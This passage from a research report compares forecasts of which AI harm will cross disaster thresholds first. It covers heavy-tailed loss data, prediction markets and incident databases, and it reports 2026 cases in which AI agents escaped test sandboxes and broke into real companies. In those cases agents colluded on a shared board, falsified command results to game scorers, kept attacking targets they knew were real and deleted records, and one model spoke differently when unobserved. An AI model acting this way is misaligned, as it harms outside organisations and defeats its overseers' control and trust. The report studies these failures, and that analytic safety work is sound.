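| Epidemics | Deaths | Below 1 | Less than 10 times |

The terrorism exponent comes from 2007 work by Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch. Clauset and Ryan Woodard later estimated that the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 over the roughly 40 years of their data had been between 11% and 35%, depending on the model. The models gave fairly similar results for ordinary attacks, for which there were thousands of cases, but different results for the largest.

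In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated the power-law exponent for data breach sizes at 0.7. In 2016, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest instead found that a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, described the sizes well.

Counting leaked records may also exaggerate how heavy the tail of cyber losses is. If the cost of a breach grows with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for dollars. The difference matters for the LEAP threshold. Halstead and Righetti's history of computer worms covers 17 years and includes one attack that did about $10 billion in damage. Given that rate, a $100 billion worm would come about once every 85 years with an exponent of 0.7, or about once every 430 years with an exponent of 1.4.

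Nuclear power is the best-studied case of industrial accidents with a very heavy tail. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette found in 2017 that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, but that the tail became extremely heavy. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173 accidents in their data combined. Two events are weak evidence of exactly how heavy the tail is, but the pattern suggests that safety rules can make ordinary failures milder while doing less to limit the worst ones.

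Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2020 that epidemic death tolls have an exponent below 1. The average toll would then be infinite if tolls had no upper limit, so in practice the average depends on that limit. Álvaro Corral reanalyzed their data and found that distributions without such a heavy tail fit equally well.

Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, combined wars, famines and epidemics and counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two per century. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as frequent, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Events that killed at least 0.1% were only about four times as frequent as those that killed at least 1%, so the curve is flatter at that end. Missing records of older and smaller disasters may explain part of this.

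Steinhardt's list is more useful for showing which causes can produce disasters of that size. Technological disasters other than war had much smaller death tolls. He concludes that an event with global effects must start on a global scale or be able to spread, for example by copying itself or coordinating many people. Pathogens copy themselves, and armies coordinate people. AI software could do both, which is a reason to expect a heavy tail for misaligned AI, though no recorded event confirms it. A crash caused by driving software has no way to spread unless the same fault affects many vehicles at once.

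### How little the AI data can show

There have been too few AI disasters to fit a reliable curve. When a tail exponent a is estimated from n events above the reference size, its standard error is roughly a ÷ √n. Suppose researchers estimated domain A's exponent as 1.5 from 25 events and knew domain B's exactly. The 95% range for A's exponent would be about 0.9 to 2.1, and the crossing point could be anywhere from about $180 million to $700 billion. Collecting 25 events would take two and a half years in domain A and 250 years in domain B.

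In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the frequency of "critical" AI incidents to the chance that one would kill all eight billion people. His estimates ranged from zero to about 0.1%, depending on the distribution he assumed, and he called the fit "tenuous and poor". No distribution could have fixed this, because the incidents he used had killed few people or none.

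Larger collections of incidents may not help much. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech told TIME that trends are very difficult to see across whole datasets of AI incidents. He and his colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to classify news reports by type of harm and severity, but they have not fully validated it. Even if every report were classified correctly, very few events would be near the thresholds that forecasters use.

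### What the thresholds do to the forecasts

LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths favors domains with frequent failures. A single train crash or chemical plant failure could meet it, so a domain can rank high even if it could never kill a million people. This fits the panel's choice of infrastructure errors as one of the two leading causes.

The MIT Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Events that large would be about 140 times as rare in a domain with an exponent of 0.5, and almost three million times as rare in one with an exponent of 1.5. Raising the threshold therefore greatly favors domains that can kill people on a huge scale, which is consistent with weapons and dangerous capabilities leading the Delphi list.

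Both studies use a financial threshold of $100 billion, so the Delphi standard is no harder to meet for a cyberattack that causes only financial losses. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. With the lower figure, losses from ordinary crime could have counted as a catastrophe every year.

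The Delphi experts also disagreed most about the extremes. Their median estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. The ranking of domains by catastrophic harm is therefore less certain than a ranking by smaller harms would be, even though it gets most of the attention.

Two Metaculus questions can be compared more closely because both cover an AI malfunction before 2032 and exclude misuse. In October 2025, the site displayed both forecasts beside the older infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023).

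| Harm threshold | Chance before 2032 |
|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 80% |
| At least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 40% |

Together, these probabilities give a 40% chance that the worst malfunction falls between the two thresholds. Converting them to cumulative hazards, as in the race between domains, gives about 1.6 expected events above the lower threshold and 0.5 above the higher one. This implies a heavy tail, with an exponent of about 0.5 if deaths decide both questions and about 0.2 if money does.

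The death threshold is ten times higher in the higher question, but the money threshold is 200 times higher, which favors physical accidents over costly digital failures. Suppose both kinds of malfunction had an exponent of 1, and costly ones were ten times as common as deadly ones at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, deadly ones would be twice as common as costly ones. The order would change because of which death and dollar thresholds the question's author paired.

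The forecast for the larger event was 25% in October 2024, when a Samotsvety member cited it. It rose to 40% before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions in July 2026, so the intrusions can't explain the rise.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, has markets at more thresholds. In October 2025, its market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* gave a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. LEAP's experts gave their own event only about a 16% chance by 2031, although it requires half as many deaths. Manifold's traders may simply be more worried about AI, but they may also expect losses between $1 billion and $100 billion, which would count on Manifold but not for LEAP.

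A second set of markets asks about AI disasters before 2040 at eight numbers of deaths. In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* displayed these odds for the whole set:

| Deaths | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% |

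The odds fall by more than half between 100 deaths and 10,000, and then fall much more slowly. If AI causes a disaster with 10,000 deaths, these odds imply a 44% chance that a disaster also reaches 100 million. The exponent over that range is about 0.1, far below any in the historical data. This may be because traders had two kinds of disaster in mind: ordinary failures that kill hundreds or thousands, and a pandemic or AI takeover that could kill almost any number. If so, knowing which domain comes first at 100 deaths would be little help in predicting which comes first at a million.

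These odds deserve limited trust because the traders risk only play money and it isn't always clear which disasters count. When someone asked whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would qualify, the person who wrote the question hadn't decided. Much of the probability at the higher thresholds could depend on that decision.

For the most extreme disasters, LEAP's summary gives forecasts for AI and for all causes combined, but it does not rank individual causes. According to Forecasting Research, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance that some catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI will cause one. The median expert's 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is about equal to Steinhardt's historical rate for all causes combined.

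As of June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the human population by at least 95%.

### The first disaster and the worst one

Someone deciding how to spend money on safety could object that the first disaster matters less than the worst. In the two-domain example, A will almost certainly have the first $10 million disaster, but its expected damage is only about $300 million a year. If losses can't exceed $10 trillion, B's expected damage is about $2 billion a year, and 95% of that comes from events above $100 billion. A planner who prepared only for the likely first disaster would miss most of the expected harm.

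The usual reply is that the first disaster shapes how people respond to later risks. A has an event above $10 million about every five weeks, while B's first is ten years away on average. If one of A's disasters led governments to adopt rules that halved B's rate, those rules would prevent about $1 billion in expected damage a year, more than three times what A causes. The first disaster can therefore matter mainly for its effect on another domain.

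That reply works only if the response also reduces risk in the more dangerous domain. Rules that halved A's rate and did nothing to B's would prevent only $150 million in losses a year. After an infrastructure failure, for example, governments might require more testing of control software, which would do nothing to stop a biological attack. Restricting access to the most capable models could reduce both risks, but it would be a less obvious reaction to a blackout.

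Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) showed a 69% chance that the policy response to a disaster of that size would be insufficient, though only 22 people had contributed. Governments would probably find it even harder to agree on strong measures after a disaster that killed 50 people, especially if investigators still disagreed about whether AI had caused it.

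## Why misuse is expected before harm by misaligned AI

Many people who work on AI safety expect a person to cause a disaster with AI before a misaligned AI causes one by itself, based on a comparison of what each would require. In 2026, agents from four companies broke into outside organizations' computers without being asked, which makes parts of this argument look weaker than they did a year earlier.

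### The argument

Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments already want to do harm, so misuse doesn't depend on an AI system developing a harmful tendency. They can also do the parts of the work that the AI can't. If a model writes good malicious code but can't launder money, a criminal can do the laundering. A model can therefore contribute to a disaster even if it is good at only some of the work, and developers will probably build such models before they build ones that can do all of it.

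A disaster caused by a misaligned AI's own actions requires more to go wrong than one caused by misuse. A single system must simultaneously tend toward some harmful behavior, be able to carry it out without human help, have access to something important, and escape its supervisors' control. A system that can plan might also behave well until an attempt would probably succeed, if it expects people to shut it down after a failed one.

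A person can greatly raise an attack's chance of success by doing the steps that a model usually fails. Suppose an attack has six steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10% chance of completing each of the other two. Working alone, the model would succeed 0.7% of the time. If a person did the two hard steps, with a 90% chance of completing each, the attack would succeed 53% of the time, or 81 times as often.

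That advantage can also disappear quickly. If a better model has an 80% chance on each hard step, it succeeds alone 42% of the time, and the person's help makes success only about 1.3 times as likely. The argument for expecting misuse first is therefore strongest while models are capable but still need a person's help with some steps, and nobody knows how long that period will last in each domain.

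### Amodei's and Barak's versions

Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he sorted AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The short-term risks included bias and misinformation. In the medium term, which he put two to three years away, he worried mainly about misuse, above all AI helping many more people carry out biological attacks. He classed dangers from autonomous AI as long-term.

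By June 2026, Amodei had put cyberattack ahead of biology. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had shown the risks to cybersecurity to be real, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". He gave no dates for the latter two.

A footnote to that sentence cites Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and Anthropic's data on whether AI could build better AI by itself, but gives no further argument for the sequence. In another footnote, he explains that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be much worse. His policy proposal would require outside testing of powerful models for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research all at once, rather than in the order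 he expects the risks to arrive.

Barak gives no dates, but his reasons favor a similar order. On Windows on Theory, he points out that individuals, gangs and governments all carry out cyberattacks, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. He also thinks that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or it might break rules the user obviously wanted it to keep so that it can finish the task. It doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

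If that is right, a model that monitors another model won't conspire with it, so developers can catch more failures by adding more and stronger monitors. Barak accepts that secret goals could appear in more capable models, and he thinks bounded misalignment could do extreme harm once AI does high-stakes work, including AI research. If advanced AI turns out very badly, he guesses it will be a "hot mess" in which many causes combine, rather than the result of one clear culprit.

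### The intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. They involved four models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In all four, as in the PyPI incident, the model had to find hidden text, and the prompt wrongly stated that it had no internet access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

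Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software package described earlier. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It needed an email address to publish the package, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, including looking for cryptocurrency. When these failed, it found an email provider that let it register without one. The package was online for about an hour.

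In a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in all four runs the model eventually recognized that the company was real but continued, sometimes reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records.

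An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. However, the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript. In the remaining case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no cooperation between agents in any of the four incidents. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers. Analysis of its internal activity also weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Investigators therefore can't assume that its written reasoning explains why it acted.

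Not every case resulted from a misconfiguration. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents went further than Anthropic's because they gained internet access on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. The company had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left messages for one another in a shared software store, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the store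 to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and other unknown flaws.

The agents were looking for help with the test. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right code by cheating, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

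Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other organizations.

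These agents did try to conceal what they were doing, mostly from software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents tried to make cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the falsified results the investigators saw were trials of the method and were easy to notice.

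The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is relevant to whether the agents were scheming against OpenAI, but it matters less for safety, because a false record can mislead a human investigator even if the agent wrote it for a scoring program.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another organization during a capture-the-flag exercise, the same kind of test Anthropic had used. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the disclosure raised basic questions about how Meta contained its models. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the incident who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full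 retrospective.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a test in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), said the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped each time it identified the company as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information. There is no known finding of concealment, but there is much less public evidence than for Anthropic and OpenAI.

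The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the Google and Meta cases and in Anthropic's four, and its spokesperson said that Google's incident involved the same issue that had affected other AI developers. So the cases aren't independent evidence of how often developers leave a test environment open. They are better evidence about the models, since systems from three developers all attacked real organizations when they had the opportunity. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with OpenAI's case, in which an agent found an unknown flaw and used it to get online.

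### How the premises hold up

People with harmful aims are already using AI. Google reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were using it to look for software flaws. In another case, Google believes it may have prevented a wide-scale attack by finding the attacker's exploit first. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a case of misuse, came only about four months before the earliest of the Claude intrusions.

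The events of 2026 give less support to the idea that harmful tendencies in AI are rare. The agents needed only a difficult task and a tendency to persist, not anything like a terrorist's motive. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5, though such reasoning has generally become less common in its newer models.

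Agents can also help one another with steps they can't complete alone, which reduces the advantage of having a person involved. Some of OpenAI's agents searched for credentials, others worked on exploits, and others coordinated. An agent that was stuck could ask the group for help. In biology, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, so a misaligned AI would need to hire, deceive or persuade people. The argument that misuse will come first is therefore stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

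If harm requires several things to go wrong at once, that is a good reason to expect delay only if those things are fairly independent. They aren't independent in a test of hacking ability, because the developer chooses a very capable model, tells it to attack something, gives it tools and turns off the usual safeguards.

The four conditions (tendency, ability, access and failed oversight) are much more likely to hold together if they are correlated. Suppose, as an invented example, that each holds in 10% of AI projects. If they are independent, all four hold in one project in 10,000. Now suppose that 5% of projects are of a risky type in which each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding, and that the conditions are rarer elsewhere, so each still holds in 10% of projects overall. All four then hold in about 2% of projects, roughly 200 times as many. A utility has good reasons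 to avoid this combination, but a company that gives agents broad permissions to save time could recreate it.

None of the agents waited for a better opportunity in the way the argument imagines. Some of OpenAI's agents did hold back when another agent asked them to while it prepared the next step, but that was a pause within an attack. Waiting makes sense for a system with a long-term aim if

chance of success later × chance of still being there to try > chance of success now

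If an AI would have a 5% chance of success today and a 60% chance in a year, waiting is better as long as it has more than about an 8% chance of lasting the year with its aims intact. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model might have little reason to wait unless it expected its successor to share its aims. A reckless agent whose only aim is to finish today's task has no reason to wait. The waiting argument could therefore be right about misaligned AIs with longer-term aims but not apply to reckless agents of the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

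### Early arrival or small accidents?

People have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from these incidents. Some conclude that harm by misaligned AI has arrived earlier than expected. Companies run huge numbers of agents, and an agent can do damage even if no one wants it to. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

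The other conclusion is that these were accidents in badly isolated tests and have little to do with disasters. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about the attacker, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. Anthropic took a similar view at first. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe as the four.

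The low number of incidents is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the company had meant to isolate these tests, and most of the runs may have had no internet access. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Isolation probably prevented many more intrusions than good behavior did, at least for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 30% of attempts, though only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

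Both conclusions can be right because they answer different questions. If any harm counts, misaligned AI has already caused some, since several organizations had to deal with intrusions that no person had ordered. None of the reported damage comes near the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Estimating when a disaster might happen requires knowing the chance that an intrusion exceeds that threshold, and incidents this small give almost no information about it. The incidents are a good reason to raise estimates of how often agents will attempt something harmful and succeed.

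### Whether misalignment stays bounded

Barak published his essay eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack fits his description in most respects. The agents broke obvious rules to pass a test, which is what he means by a model being too eager to complete its task.

The cooperation between agents fits less well with Barak's argument that models with different instructions wouldn't collude. These agents had different tasks but worked together for days, and some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. However, some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

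Barak's claim was about monitors, and none of these agents was assigned to monitor the others. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This supports Barak's optimism, although OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the attack. Anthropic's result was more troubling, because it showed that a monitor can fail without colluding. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

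Amodei warned about swarms of AI agents in September 2026. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take that danger seriously even if each agent's misalignment is bounded, because the agents achieved more together than any one of them could have alone. A developer that tests agents one at a time might miss dangerous behavior that appears only when they act as a group.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's agents did this, but gaming a test is far less serious than a takeover, and his forecast depends on the same tendency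 persisting in far more capable systems.

Christiano's statement is hard to combine with the LEAP panel's forecasts, though it doesn't directly contradict the usual order, since a misuse disaster could still come before a takeover. Suppose "high risk" means 20% within three years, an average hazard rate of about 0.074 a year. The LEAP experts' 16% chance of an AI disaster by 2031 is roughly 0.035 a year. Even if every disaster in their forecast came from misuse or accidents, misaligned AI would have about a two-thirds chance of being first. Someone who accepts Christiano's forecast and still expects misuse to come first must think misuse is much more dangerous than the panel does. But if the takeover risk is concentrated near the end of the three years, as it would be with a growing hazard rate, misuse has more time to come first.

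### Safeguards and mixed cases

The misuse-first argument compares the risk from people who use AI with the risk from AI that acts alone, but developers influence both. Commercial models have safeguards that block many hacking requests. Developers turn these off to measure how dangerous a model is, so a model may be least restricted when only the developer's staff and contractors can use it. Few criminals have access to the model then, but it has many opportunities to behave in misaligned ways, as events in 2026 showed.

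In the invented four-domain example, cyberattacks and biological attacks together cause 0.065 disasters a year, and misaligned agents cause 0.01. If safeguards cut misuse by about 85% and left the risk from misaligned agents unchanged, misuse and misaligned agents would be equally likely to cause the first disaster.

The same safeguards can reduce both misuse and harm by misaligned AI. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, meant to stop people from misusing it for hacking, would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym tasks. Using these protections in internal tests as well would reduce the risk from misaligned agents, but the tests would then measure less of what the models can do.

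Some events are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. In all the test intrusions, people had asked the model to attack a different target. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to hack anything, but criminals do give such instructions. If a gang orders an agent to lock one company's files and the agent also disables a hospital to reach them, the gang intended a crime but not the harm to the hospital. Investigators might easily attribute the whole event to misuse.

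Criminals could also exploit misaligned behavior. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover this. Another agent then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. An attacker who could post to the same message board might have directed the agents the same way. Other agents copied private test data into a public dataset. If they had published passwords instead, criminals could have used them to do much more damage than the agents did.

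Open-weight models make misuse more likely to cause harm first, because criminals can remove their safeguards. If half of the misuse in the four-domain example involved such models, misuse would still cause 0.0325 disasters a year even with perfect safeguards on all other models, more than three times the rate for misaligned agents. But people who remove a model's safeguards may also remove whatever kept its own behavior within bounds, so the attackers may not have intended some of those disasters.

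## How the expected order compares with harms recorded so far

Public databases now cover about ten years of AI incidents. Forecasters can use them to compare the expected order with what has happened, but most of the recorded harms are small, and most were recorded only because a journalist noticed them.

### Counts by domain, cause and severity

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents 13 months earlier. Some of the growth comes from editors adding older events. The nonprofit Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the yearly number of incidents at under 100 until 2022 and at 362 in 2025.

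The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries in early December. Many are hazards, which haven't caused harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that hazards made up 37% of the total earlier in the year. One entry is Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, which the monitor's software classified as a hazard with death as the type of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) removed hazards and duplicates from the monitor and two other collections, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

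MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't a separate collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the current total at 1,600. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks down the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on June 10, 2026.

| MIT domain | Incidents | Share |
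|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents involving malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents were intentional. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people rather than by AI systems.

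Accidents were more prominent at first. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that before 2023 the systems cited most often included automated vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered incidents involving those three combined.

Few of the recorded harms are severe. For direct financial harm, the tracker gives 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents a rating of 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and only ten a rating of 5. Ratings for harm to infrastructure are even more concentrated at the low end, so the tracker shows little sign yet of the infrastructure errors that the LEAP panel expected to be a leading cause of disaster. These ratings are rough. In a pilot check of ten incidents, agreement between two human experts on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement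 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

### How an incident gets into the record

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who send in news articles and editors who check them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its submissions. The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported their own failures in fewer than 2% of incidents.

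One editor's choice of where to search can change the database's incident counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton had decided to search the local press there. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. Small differences at each step compound. If each step lets through 80% of one kind of incident and 60% of another, the database will contain 5.6 times as many of the first kind even if both are equally common. A chatbot's shocking answer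 to an American teenager passes these steps easily. A biased credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English may never appear in the database, and governments may keep terrorism-related cases secret.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, while the press covers each routine incident less. The rise in fraud is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

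Entries also differ greatly in size, so a count of entries gives a fake-puppy scam the same weight as the Minab school strike. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users.

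### The earliest events at each level of harm

Dated events are more useful than totals for determining which harm came first. The table lists the earliest well-documented candidates, though an older case could still be found.

| Level of harm | Earliest candidates | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| One death | Tesla Autopilot crash in Florida, May 2016; Uber test car in Arizona, March 2018 | Established as a contributing cause |
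| Loss above $10 million | Automated trading loss, February 2018 | Disputed |
| | Voice-cloning fraud in Hong Kong, 2020 ($35 million) | Reported by investigators |
| | Arup deepfake fraud, January 2024 (about $25 million) | Established |
| Loss above $1 billion | No established event | |
| 50 or more deaths | No established event; strikes on Jabalia, October 2023, and Minab, February 2026 | Disputed |

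### The first deaths

In May 2016, with Autopilot steering, Joshua Brown's Tesla drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation, and found that Autopilot's design had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods. A Chinese family blames Autopilot for a crash four months earlier, but Tesla said at first that it couldn't tell whether the system had been on because the car was too damaged.

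A death like Brown's could have been predicted from either the scale of deployment or weak regulation. Tesla had sold Autopilot to ordinary drivers without needing a regulator's approval, and said that its customers had driven about 130 million miles with it. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate the chance of at least one death over the distance Tesla reported was 76%.

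The Uber death fits less well. When the company's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, Uber's fleet had driven only about three million miles. Human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. The death could have been predicted from weak regulation but not from scale. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while the computer was driving. The number of attackers and barriers to entry are irrelevant to both deaths, since nobody meant to cause them.

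Far more people used recommendation algorithms than Autopilot in 2016, but a bad video suggestion is much less likely to kill someone than a steering error at highway speed. A forecaster who looked only at the number of users would have wrongly expected recommendation algorithms to kill someone first. The suicides that families attribute to chatbots came later, after chatbots had gained a mass audience.

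### The first large losses

The first candidate for an AI-caused loss above $10 million is an accident, though it may not count. On February 14, 2018, the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li lost more than $20 million in an account run by K1, a system that read news and social media to predict stock prices. He and the firm that managed the account went to court over whether the firm had exaggerated K1's abilities. Investors also lose money without AI, so the loss alone doesn't establish that K1 malfunctioned.

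In early 2020, criminals cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a branch manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates believed at least 17 people were involved. The case became public only in October 2021, through an American court filing. Between the fraud and its disclosure, the property company Zillow began losing money on houses it had bought using its pricing algorithm, and it wrote off $304 million in the third quarter of 2021.

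Arup, a British engineering company, lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) to a deepfake scam in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call and recognized several colleagues, who were all deepfakes. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The criminals didn't break into any of Arup's systems. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later made a rough deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software.

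Low barriers and many motivated actors made the Arup fraud predictable. They explain the 2020 case less well, because convincing voice cloning was harder then and the criminals seem to have needed a sizable organization. The speed of damage was not decisive for Arup, because a phone call to head office before the transfers could have stopped the fraud.

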